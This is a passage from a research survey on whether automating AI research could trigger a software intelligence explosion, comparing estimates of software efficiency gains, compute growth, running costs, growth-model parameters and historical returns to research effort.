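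The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures come from extending the curves across several orders of magnitude of compute. Even if the measured difference between the two curves is off by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent gains still make up most of the total. Researchers have studied how to scale transformers much more thoroughly than LSTMs, so better tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The work also covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models, and includes no experiments on training data. Still, it shows that the same inventions can produce very different rates of progress, depending on the scale and the older model used for comparison.

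### The cost of running a model

Training efficiency determines how capable a model a company can build with its chips, while running cost determines how many copies of that model it can afford to use. The two often improve together, but estimates of their rates of improvement are far apart.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Across the benchmarks, the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year, ranging from 7- to 10-fold for games to 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. For example, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

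These are prices, so they also reflect competition between companies and cheaper hardware. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. If buyers got the full benefit of that growth, the rest of the fall in prices, about 9-fold a year, came from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins.

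The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and two years later it falls by less than 5-fold a year. If this applied to the first system as good as a human AI researcher, its developer could run many times more copies for the same money within a year. But Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. A developer running its own system doesn't pay that markup, so its costs would fall more slowly than the market price.

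Other methods give quite different answers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used more than 21,000 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, only about halved each year. The results differ partly because Zhu tracked prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that reached each score.

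Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used enough extra tokens to cancel out the lower price per token. This affects the estimate of 20 million automated researchers, which depends on how many tokens a day of research takes. If newer models need ten times as many, the same money will buy fewer researchers than one would expect from the price per token alone.

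Zhu's results suggest that benchmarks can rank models well and still give the wrong rate of progress. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

### How fast training compute is growing

The compute used to train the leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% interval is 4- to 6-fold), or roughly 10,000-fold in total. The growth comes from using more and better chips and training for longer. The cost of training has risen about 3.5-fold a year.

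Some of this growth will be hard to sustain. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense and expects companies to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth would drop from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once.

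The supply of chips is a more lasting limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about 6-fold in 2023. The leading companies' compute has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. This can continue for a while because most of the world's AI compute still belongs to others. Once the leading companies have most of it, their compute can't keep growing much faster than the total supply. Epoch AI expects this slowdown within a few years unless chip production speeds up, which would be difficult because the industry already invests close to a trillion dollars a year.

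### What faster software would add

These rates are easiest to combine as powers of ten, because the exponents add. If compute grows 5-fold in a year (10^0.70) and software makes it 6 times more efficient (10^0.78), effective compute grows 30-fold (10^1.48).

Suppose that automated researchers triple the pace of software progress while compute grows as before. Software then contributes 2.33 powers of ten a year instead of 0.78, and total growth in effective compute rises from 1.48 powers of ten a year to 3.03. Overall progress is about twice as fast, rather than three times, because compute grows no faster than before. This assumes that each tenfold gain in effective compute improves capabilities by about the same amount, as in the ECI calculation.

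The result depends on which estimate of software progress is right. In the table, compute growth stays at 5-fold a year, and the last column shows how many times faster software would have to improve to fit ten years of overall progress into one.

| Source of the estimate | Software gain per year | Total now (powers of ten) | Total with software three times faster | Progress speedup | Needed for a tenfold progress speedup |
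|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.6 | 30 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1.13 | 1.99 | 1.8 | 25 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1.48 | 3.03 | 2.1 | 18 times |

Tripling the pace of software progress would just meet Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration on the highest of these estimates and would miss it on the other two. Aschenbrenner's forecast also looks less extreme when measured by overall progress. He forecast a decade of algorithmic progress in one year, assuming a normal rate of half an order of magnitude a year. If compute kept growing at its present rate, that would make overall progress about five times faster.

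If the growth of training compute fell from 5-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the total on the 2025 estimate would drop from 1.48 to 1.18, and software would have to improve about 40% faster to make up for the loss. If compute stopped growing, software would have to improve almost twice as fast. Both figures are too low if Gundlach and colleagues are right, because slower growth in compute would then also slow the measured software progress.

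The tripled pace is an assumption. To reach it, labour would probably have to speed up by well over three times, since the researchers would still have to wait for experiments. Parker and Tom, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, modelled this feedback with seven economists. They found that the most uncertain link was how much faster algorithmic progress would become with more capable models.

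## Growth models: when automated research accelerates and when it fades

Economists have a standard equation for how research turns into progress, and most growth models of automated AI research start from it. In the notation of Chan and colleagues, it is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. Bloom and colleagues estimated β at 0.2 for chips and above 3 for the US economy.

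Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional improvement in a given time:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

While people do the research, companies have to keep hiring to make up for the rise in A.

Under full automation, better software also supplies more labour. Suppose a new version does the same work with half the compute. The company can then run twice as many copies on the chips it already has, so A and E have both doubled. If every improvement works like this, E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting kA for E gives:

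growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and if λ is smaller, it falls. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If software doubles more than once, each round of research produces more than enough labour to complete the next round in the same time.

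### An accelerating case and a fading case

Chan and colleagues work through a case with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. The growth rate is then proportional to A^0.39. Each time the software doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only about 76% as long. They start from the estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months:

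4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + 2.0 + … months

Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then the pace has risen more than tenfold, so a year of progress at the old pace takes about five weeks.

This result depends heavily on the high value of λ. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. Although r determines whether progress accelerates, how quickly it accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but reaching ten times the old pace would take about two and a half years instead of one and a half.

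Suppose that λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so r is 0.5, and that automation multiplies research labour by ten overnight. Progress becomes 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times faster. But the growth rate is now proportional to A^(−0.5), so it falls as the software improves. The first tenfold software gain takes about 9 months, compared with 15 at the old pace. By then the growth rate is back to its level before automation, even though better software has multiplied the workforce by ten again. The next tenfold gain takes 28 months. After a little over two years, the software is no better than it would have been if the old pace had continued, with the usual growth in staff and compute.

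This calculation illustrates premise 4 of the sceptical argument. With ten times as many researchers, the field reaches a tenfold gain six months earlier than it otherwise would.

But a low r gives this result only if the initial jump in labour is also fairly small. If automation multiplied labour by a thousand and λ and β stayed the same, progress would start out 32 times faster. The software would improve a thousandfold in about 13 months instead of 45. That is more progress than the accelerating case achieves in 17 months, even though the pace falls throughout. This calculation assumes that λ stays at 0.5 across a thousandfold increase in labour with no extra compute for experiments, which is doubtful. Still, it shows that research can make years of progress in one year even if it slows down from the start.

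### Adding a starting jump and a ceiling

The accelerating case can't continue for long. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the last, infinitely many doublings take only about 19 months in total. According to the equation, software becomes infinitely good two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Something has to slow progress before then, and the forecast depends on how soon that happens.

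Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include both a starting jump and a ceiling. Their model begins when an AI company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, compute stays fixed. They chose a range for each of four quantities:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
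| Initial speedup in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| λ, with experiment compute held fixed | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Years of overall progress, at recent rates, before software reaches its limits | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that 900 times as much labour, from 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, speeds up software progress only eightfold. One of their methods was a formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally and each can partly replace the other. It gives a speed-up of 5.5 times from the faster thinking and a further 2.8 times from the extra researchers, who add less because they duplicate some of each other's work. Together these speed up progress by a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower figure partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some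 of the easiest improvements.

The ceiling is mostly guesswork, as they acknowledge. They assume that training the first such system takes about 10²⁸ calculations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴. Matching human learning would therefore be a 10,000-fold efficiency gain, give or take a factor of 100. They estimate that the best possible learning is another 4 to 10 powers of ten more efficient than human learning, for a total gain of 6 to 16 powers of ten. For example, even a machine learning expert spends only a small part of life learning about machine learning, and AI could learn from much better teaching material. The largest well-documented gains in training efficiency are only around a hundredfold. In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling and reaches zero there.

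Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, at least three years of overall AI progress at recent rates took place within one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years did. They attribute half of recent progress to software, so with compute fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress.

The assumed initial speedup alone would give nearly the same percentages. Making six years of software progress in one year requires an average pace six times the old one, and the assumed range gives a 60% chance of starting above that. Making ten years of overall progress requires a pace twenty times the old one, and the chance of starting above that is 17%. The model's unrounded results are 57% and 18%. Over a full year, the runs that accelerate seem to roughly cancel out the runs that fade.

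With the middle values, progress hardly accelerates. Each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before, compared with 24% less in the case from Chan and colleagues, and r falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. But acceleration matters for the most extreme outcomes. Fitting ten years of overall progress into four months requires a pace 60 times the old one. No starting value in the range is that fast, so the 12% of runs that achieve it do so by accelerating.

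The 60% figure is therefore only as reliable as the estimate of the initial speedup, which comes from small surveys of AI researchers and from formulas that assume labour can replace compute fairly easily. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They also note that holding compute fixed is conservative, since companies would probably keep adding chips.

### Does better software mean proportionally more labour?

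The equation E = kA is exactly right when an improvement only makes the AI cheaper to run. The company then gets more copies of the AI but no better ones, so it could run a billion automated researchers without any of them being superhuman. Ord (2026) calls this an efficiency explosion rather than an intelligence explosion in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He regards such models as a rough lower bound, because the AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

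When an improvement makes the AI more capable instead, modellers have to decide how many extra researchers the gain is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that labour still grows in proportion to software quality, but call this "potentially questionable". Some critics go further and doubt that twice the effective compute would give twice the research. Doubling a chatbot's thinking time or training compute doesn't double the quality of its answers, and steady gains in accuracy take exponentially more compute.

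Part of the answer is that ten copies can investigate ten different ideas, even if ten attempts at one idea would be little better than a single attempt. Copying also has an advantage over hiring, because a company that keeps hiring eventually has to accept less able people, while every copy of its best automated researcher is as good as the original.

But copies share the same blind spots. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell considers the similarity of today's AI copies a severe limitation, but one that better training could eventually remove.

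The assumption could also be too pessimistic. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, a gain in capability is worth more than a proportional increase in numbers. Davidson and Houlden assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as quadrupling the number of copies. This judgement doubles their estimate of r, and the evidence for it comes from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

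Trammell's main objection, which would apply even if E did grow in proportion to A, is that the standard equation allows any rate of progress as long as there are enough researchers. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes with today's tools. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

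Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology* to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work, coordinate and combine their results. Software that manages teams of AI agents is an example. The labour that counts is then either the labour available or the labour these tools can use productively, whichever is smaller. There are three possibilities:

- If the tools improve at least as fast as the labour grows, the standard result holds.
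- If they improve more slowly than that but still faster than the technology as a whole, progress still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising.

AI research has limits of this kind. Each step of a training run needs the result of the previous step, so more chips allow more runs at once but may not make any single run faster. A million researchers would also each need a different task worth doing. Trammell expects a large one-time gain because AI copies can easily share what they know.

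Nobody knows how soon the limit would matter. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, and still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion. Someone could test the idea by giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same research problem and the same amount of time, and finding the point where extra agents stop helping. Until then, the objection mainly weakens forecasts of how long an acceleration would last, and has less bearing on the first months, when the one-time gain would probably help most.

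### Tasks that only people can do

The models so far have assumed that AI does all the research. If people still had to do some of it, their part could limit the pace of the rest. Suppose research needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, and AI could do unlimited amounts of 90% of the work. The human researchers could all move to the remaining 10%, and research would go at most ten times faster. If only 1% remained, the limit would be a hundred times. So it matters how quickly the human share shrinks, even if it never reaches zero.

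Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek study this problem in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (July 2026). In their basic model, growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13% of tasks, as they explain in World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. The threshold is this low because the model rules out bottlenecks, so slow progress on human tasks can't hold back overall progress. They believe bottlenecks matter in reality. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker contributes less as their number grows, and growth trails off. But they also show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset this.

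This result is only indirect evidence about a software intelligence explosion because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it is for a setting where AI improves hardware as well as software. There is also no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers software progress with compute and human staff fixed. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

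An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do hold up everything else. With improvements in capability alone, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own value of r, and both values must be above 1.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency gains let a unit of compute do about 2.5 times as much work each year as the year before, while the research staff of leading labs has grown about 2.4-fold a year. These rates give an r of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

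The estimate for capability starts with METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long they take skilled people. This length has recently doubled about every 131 days. From how METR's tasks vary in length, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. About 46% of the growth in task length comes from software, and the rest comes from compute, which this model holds fixed. The resulting r is 3.45.

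Under Tadepalli's central assumption about how well plentiful AI work can substitute for scarce human work, research could speed up by at most about 370 times, rather than ten, if people still had to do the last 10% of tasks. This is one reason the capability figure is so high.

When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both values were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the lower of the two values in 80% of draws, which is a more robust finding. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

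The price data in the previous section, though affected by profit margins, show how widely estimates of the efficiency r could vary. Roodman and Bye's prices fell about 9-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, which would put r near 2.6. Zhu's prices only halved each year, which would put r near 0.8, or near 0.3 after the same adjustment.

The model doesn't include experiment compute, so a shortage of chips for testing ideas can't slow progress, though this is one of the strongest reasons to doubt an explosion. It also leaves out one of the strongest reasons to expect an explosion, because it treats an AI that chooses research directions better than any person as merely more efficient at that task. And it assumes that some human tasks always remain, so it doesn't apply to fully automated research.

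### The time between generations

The standard equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately helped produce the next. In practice, a company has to build each new system before the system can contribute. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time* and shows that it can change the outcome completely.

Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the AI runs on those computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year because the AI now thinks twice as fast, and the third takes six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years.

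If no generation can take less than three months, every doubling after the first four takes three months, and speed grows 16-fold a year until something else limits it. This growth rate is extremely high, but it no longer rises. Ord proves that with any minimum generation time, progress never becomes infinite in finite time, however large the gain from each generation.

Generation times vary widely. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, designing a better initial training process takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

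In the 17-month case, the third doubling takes 2.6 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. But according to Chan and colleagues, long training runs can take three months or more. To keep to that schedule, a company would have to gain several doublings from each new model, keep improving the same model after its initial training, or use some of the efficiency gains to shorten its training runs. Nobody has shown how much these methods can achieve.

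Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of retraining in a version of their model where companies use some software gains to shorten training, and the results hardly changed. But in that version, training runs can keep getting shorter for as long as progress accelerates, and Ord doubts that they can.

Ord thinks growth in an explosion could first speed up as AI shortens the generation time, then settle at a fast but steady rate once generations can't get any shorter, and finally level off as software approaches its limits. The explosion would still be dramatic if the steady rate were, say, ten times the human pace.

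Ord also warns against reading too much into short-term measurements. Growth rates can keep rising without the thing being measured ever reaching infinity. Yet if some measure of AI grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the standard equation would suggest that it was heading for infinity. An r above 1 today is also only limited evidence of a long explosion, because r can change as the software improves.

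### Acceleration before full automation

AI could speed up its own development well before it does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of METR researchers and economists, model this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026). They focus on *self-sustaining acceleration*, which begins when AI systems contribute enough for progress to speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. Today's fast progress isn't enough to meet this definition, because staff and compute are growing too.

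*RSI Simulator* is a web game from the investment firm Paradigm, based on these economic models. According to the game, the critical number is how strongly the rate of discovery responds to the capabilities of current models. In the standard equation with full automation, this number is 1 + λ − β. If it is above 1, making software 10% better makes its monthly improvement more than 10% larger, so its growth rate rises. With partial automation, the response is weaker because better software adds to only part of the research labour.

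Cunningham and colleagues suggest values for the links in this feedback loop, but the two authors from METR call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, conclude that by September 2026 productivity gains from AI had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems were probably getting close. That conclusion depends on figures AI companies mostly don't publish, especially how they divide research spending among people, experiment compute and the compute that runs their AI researchers.

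Self-sustaining acceleration would not guarantee a software intelligence explosion, because it could be too slow to fit years of progress into months, or it could stop early. The METR researchers list several things that could stop it, including shortages of data or compute and AI systems that are good at research but not much else. They don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Paradigm suggests that progress might come in spurts, with acceleration stopping long before software reaches its limits, especially if compute remains scarce.

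## Estimates of how fast AI research gets harder

Fully automated research accelerates only if r is above 1. Researchers estimate r from the years when people did the research. They choose a measure of how good the software was and a measure of how much research went into it, then compare how fast the two grew.

Image recognition is a simple example. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use an estimate that the efficiency of this software doubled every 9 months from 2012 to 2022. Their figures imply that the number of people publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. If both grew steadily, then:

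r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort = 13 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.4

This division can be badly wrong when growth is uneven. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program with 255 measurements of its progress between 2013 and 2024. Its efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests its developers ran grew 23% a year, so the division gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full equation to all the measurements, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The simple division was almost three times too high and put r above 1 instead of below it, although the fitted estimate is too close to 1 to rule out an r of 1. The number of tests also measures how many experiments the developers ran, not how much thinking they did.

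Records for other fields are less detailed, giving only an average growth rate over several years or decades. For these fields, Erdil and colleagues began with a wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 37, and used the growth rates to narrow it.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | r by simple division | Fitted r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
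| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Solving logic puzzles (SAT solvers) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

For computer vision, the fitted value is almost the same as the result of the division, because a single growth rate provides little information for correcting it. If detailed data lowered this estimate by the same proportion as for chess, r would be about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect that, but the data can't rule it out.

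### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method in 2025 to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers on each subject, using OpenAlex, a database of academic publications. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. Chan and colleagues, who base their case for acceleration on these estimates, also report the 90% intervals. The last two columns of the table show what the ends of each interval would mean under full automation, assuming that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of work done.

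| Subfield | 90% interval for r | Length of each doubling compared with the last, at the low end | At the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.727–2.094 | 1.3 times as long | 0.70 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.380–2.708 | 3.1 times as long | 0.65 times |
| Language models | 1.069–3.212 | 0.96 times as long | 0.62 times |

Two of the three intervals include values below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with progress either fading or accelerating. The interval for language models is entirely above 1, but its lower end is barely above 1. Language models matter most because the first automated researchers will probably be built on them.

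The true uncertainty is wider than these intervals, which don't account for the possibility that the equation is wrong, that the number of authors is a poor measure of research effort, or that software didn't improve at a constant rate. The three results also share a method, so an error in it would affect all of them.

Ho and Whitfill made another estimate that doesn't rely on counting authors. They looked at OpenAI from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 until 2025. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while they put software progress across the field at about 3-fold a year. To combine compute and staff into one measure of research effort, they used each one's share of the research budget. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which makes the compute share 59%. A more detailed calculation gave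 75%, and they settled on 67%. With the growth rates as natural logarithms:

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This result depends heavily on the rate of software progress. The newer estimate that training efficiency improves 6-fold a year would put r at about 1.6, while the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for earlier years would put it at about 0.6.

This value of r also applies to a company whose staff and compute both grow, but in a software intelligence explosion only the labour grows. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for two-thirds, doubling the labour alone raises the total by only 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates of r would then have to be divided by three. This would put all of them below 1, including the estimate for language models, which would fall from 1.9 to about 0.6.

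So the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 are evidence for a software intelligence explosion only if fixed compute matters much less than this calculation assumes. The calculation could also be too optimistic, because it assumes extra labour can make up for some of the missing compute. If labour can't replace compute at all, progress on fixed hardware won't accelerate, however high r is.

### Eth and Davidson's estimate

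Eth and Davidson reached a more favourable conclusion in March 2025, using a wider range of evidence. They collected estimates of how long different kinds of AI software took to double in efficiency, which ranged from 25 days for a program that played the video game Dota to about 16 months for image recognition. They gave the most weight to language models, where training efficiency had doubled about every 8 months and the cost of running a model had halved about every 4 months. They took 6 months as a reasonable figure for both.

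They based their estimates of research effort mainly on author counts from Erdil and colleagues. They also made a rough estimate of r for computer science as a whole. The typical algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4, though they warn that the assumptions behind this figure are questionable.

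They then adjusted the estimates in both directions. They raised r by up to a factor of two because the data leave out improvements made after the main training run and methods that make models run faster. They allowed up to another factor of two for new capabilities that efficiency measurements miss. After these adjustments, their best guess for the historical r was about 1 to 4.

Finally, they lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 because compute would be fixed, and researchers need chips for experiments. Each increase in computing power has also let researchers try algorithms at a new scale and pick out the easiest discoveries there. With fixed hardware, researchers would have to keep searching at the same scale.

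Eth and Davidson therefore think r has probably been above 1, but their range for an automated loop on fixed hardware is 0.5 to 2. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%, if people don't deliberately prevent one.

They stopped at halving r because better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, they could run far more experiments of that size without buying new chips. This is a good reason to doubt that fixed compute would stop progress, but it doesn't show that halving r is enough. Dividing their historical range by three, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, would give an r of about 0.3 to 1.3.

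### Which way the estimates could be wrong

The most serious problem with the historical estimates of r is that growth in compute probably makes them too high. Researchers had more chips for experiments every year, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to additional researchers came from additional hardware. The scale-dependent gains that Gundlach and colleagues found also raise the estimates.

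If experiment compute grew faster than the number of authors, the author-based estimates are still too high after dividing by three. Suppose software and authors both doubled every year while compute quadrupled. The author count would give an r of 1, or about 0.33 after dividing by three. But if compute makes up two-thirds of research effort, total effort grew 3.2-fold a year, and the correct r would be 0.6 with both inputs growing and 0.2 with compute fixed.

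Leaving out improvements made after the main training run has the opposite effect. These include further training on particular tasks, better instructions to the model, and software that lets it use tools. Eth and Davidson cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same as the 2.8-fold yearly gain from better training algorithms. If so, total software progress was about twice as fast as the usual measurements show.

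That would double r only if the research behind these improvements grew no faster than the rest of the field, which is doubtful for such a young area. Also, the 6-fold annual gain in training efficiency already includes much of this work, so doubling an r based on that figure would count many of the same gains twice.

Author counts could make r too high or too low. They can be so broad that they include many people whose work is unrelated to the progress in question, or so narrow that they miss useful work in neighbouring fields. For example, language models use residual connections (shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers), which came largely from computer vision.

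The estimate of r depends on how fast the number of relevant researchers grew, not on how many there were. In computer vision, the 13-month doubling time implies that the number of authors rose about 600-fold in ten years. Many of them had probably worked on vision already and switched to deep learning. If the relevant research effort doubled every two years, r would be 2.7 instead of 1.4, and if it doubled every 8 months, r would be 0.9.

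Counting authors also gives equal weight to a leading researcher and a student with one paper. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) instead counts people employed in occupations relevant to AI research and includes computing resources as a separate input, so it doesn't attribute all progress to people. But employment figures don't show who worked on the most important ideas either.

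Rapid progress may also be both a cause and a result of a field's growth, because promising fields attract researchers. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects in chess but didn't find one, and they say this could bias their result in either direction.

It is unclear how using training efficiency to measure progress affects the estimates of r for AI. The size of an automated workforce depends on running costs, but the estimates are mostly based on training costs. In image recognition, running and training efficiency improved at almost the same rate, with doubling times of 15 and 16 months according to OpenAI. For language models, prices are an imperfect guide but suggest that running costs have fallen faster than training costs.

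Ho and Whitfill also point out that intelligence has plausibly improved much more slowly than efficiency. Measuring output by intelligence would lower r.

These biases point in different directions but won't necessarily cancel out. The growth of compute and the missing post-training gains could each change r by a factor of two or three, more than enough to move any central estimate across 1. Even an accurate estimate would describe only the years it covers, and r may be lower by the time AI can do the whole research job.

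### From steady growth to a sudden jump

The equation behind these estimates originally described whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The AI data cover much faster growth, but they don't include a jump from a few thousand researchers to millions.

There is also a statistical reason why steady growth reveals little about a sudden jump. When research effort and software both grow at constant rates, we can estimate the ratio r = λ/β from the data, but not λ or β separately. The immediate effect of adding researchers depends on λ alone.

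Erdil and colleagues found this problem even in 67 years of data on the US economy. Research effort and productivity had risen so closely together that the data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately. For computer vision, where they had just one growth rate, their 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.02. Across that interval, a thousandfold increase in researchers would initially make progress anywhere from 7 times to a billion billion times faster, so the data provide almost no information about the size of the initial speedup.

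Modellers therefore use different values of λ. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.14. It starts from the chess estimate of about 0.4, chosen because the chess data were by far the best, and lowers it because doubling research spending less than doubles the labour it buys. Doubling the input makes progress 10% faster under *GATE*'s value, compared with 2.6 times as fast under Chan and colleagues' value.

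The limits on parallel work that Trammell described for Epoch AI would also make historical growth rates a less reliable guide to whether progress accelerates at all. Knowing that software grew faster than research effort would no longer be enough to tell. Ho and Whitfill agree that the standard equation needs such a limit, but say that including it makes the model harder to estimate.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

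Ho and Whitfill think further statistical work on the existing data would add little. They think experiments are now the best way to make progress, and they propose three kinds.

Researchers could measure how much software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms by training old and new algorithms on both old and new datasets. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely. But one would still be possible, because AI systems can also improve data by filtering it, checking answers and writing new problems.

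Another approach is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much useful innovation each group produces. This would avoid a problem with the historical data, in which the best-funded labs also tend to have the best researchers and the most inside knowledge. If researchers with a tenth of the compute made nearly as many useful discoveries, fixed hardware would be much less of an obstacle than the budget shares suggest.

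They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If so, automated researchers could find improvements with little compute and save the large runs for the best candidates. If small experiments are often misleading, a larger workforce would produce many more ideas than it could properly test.

Some work of this last kind already exists, and it suggests that compute matters. In small-scale training runs, Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes save more compute as models grow. Josephson's team reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the algorithms that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Neither result rules out better ways of predicting large-scale performance from small experiments, which a large automated workforce could work on.

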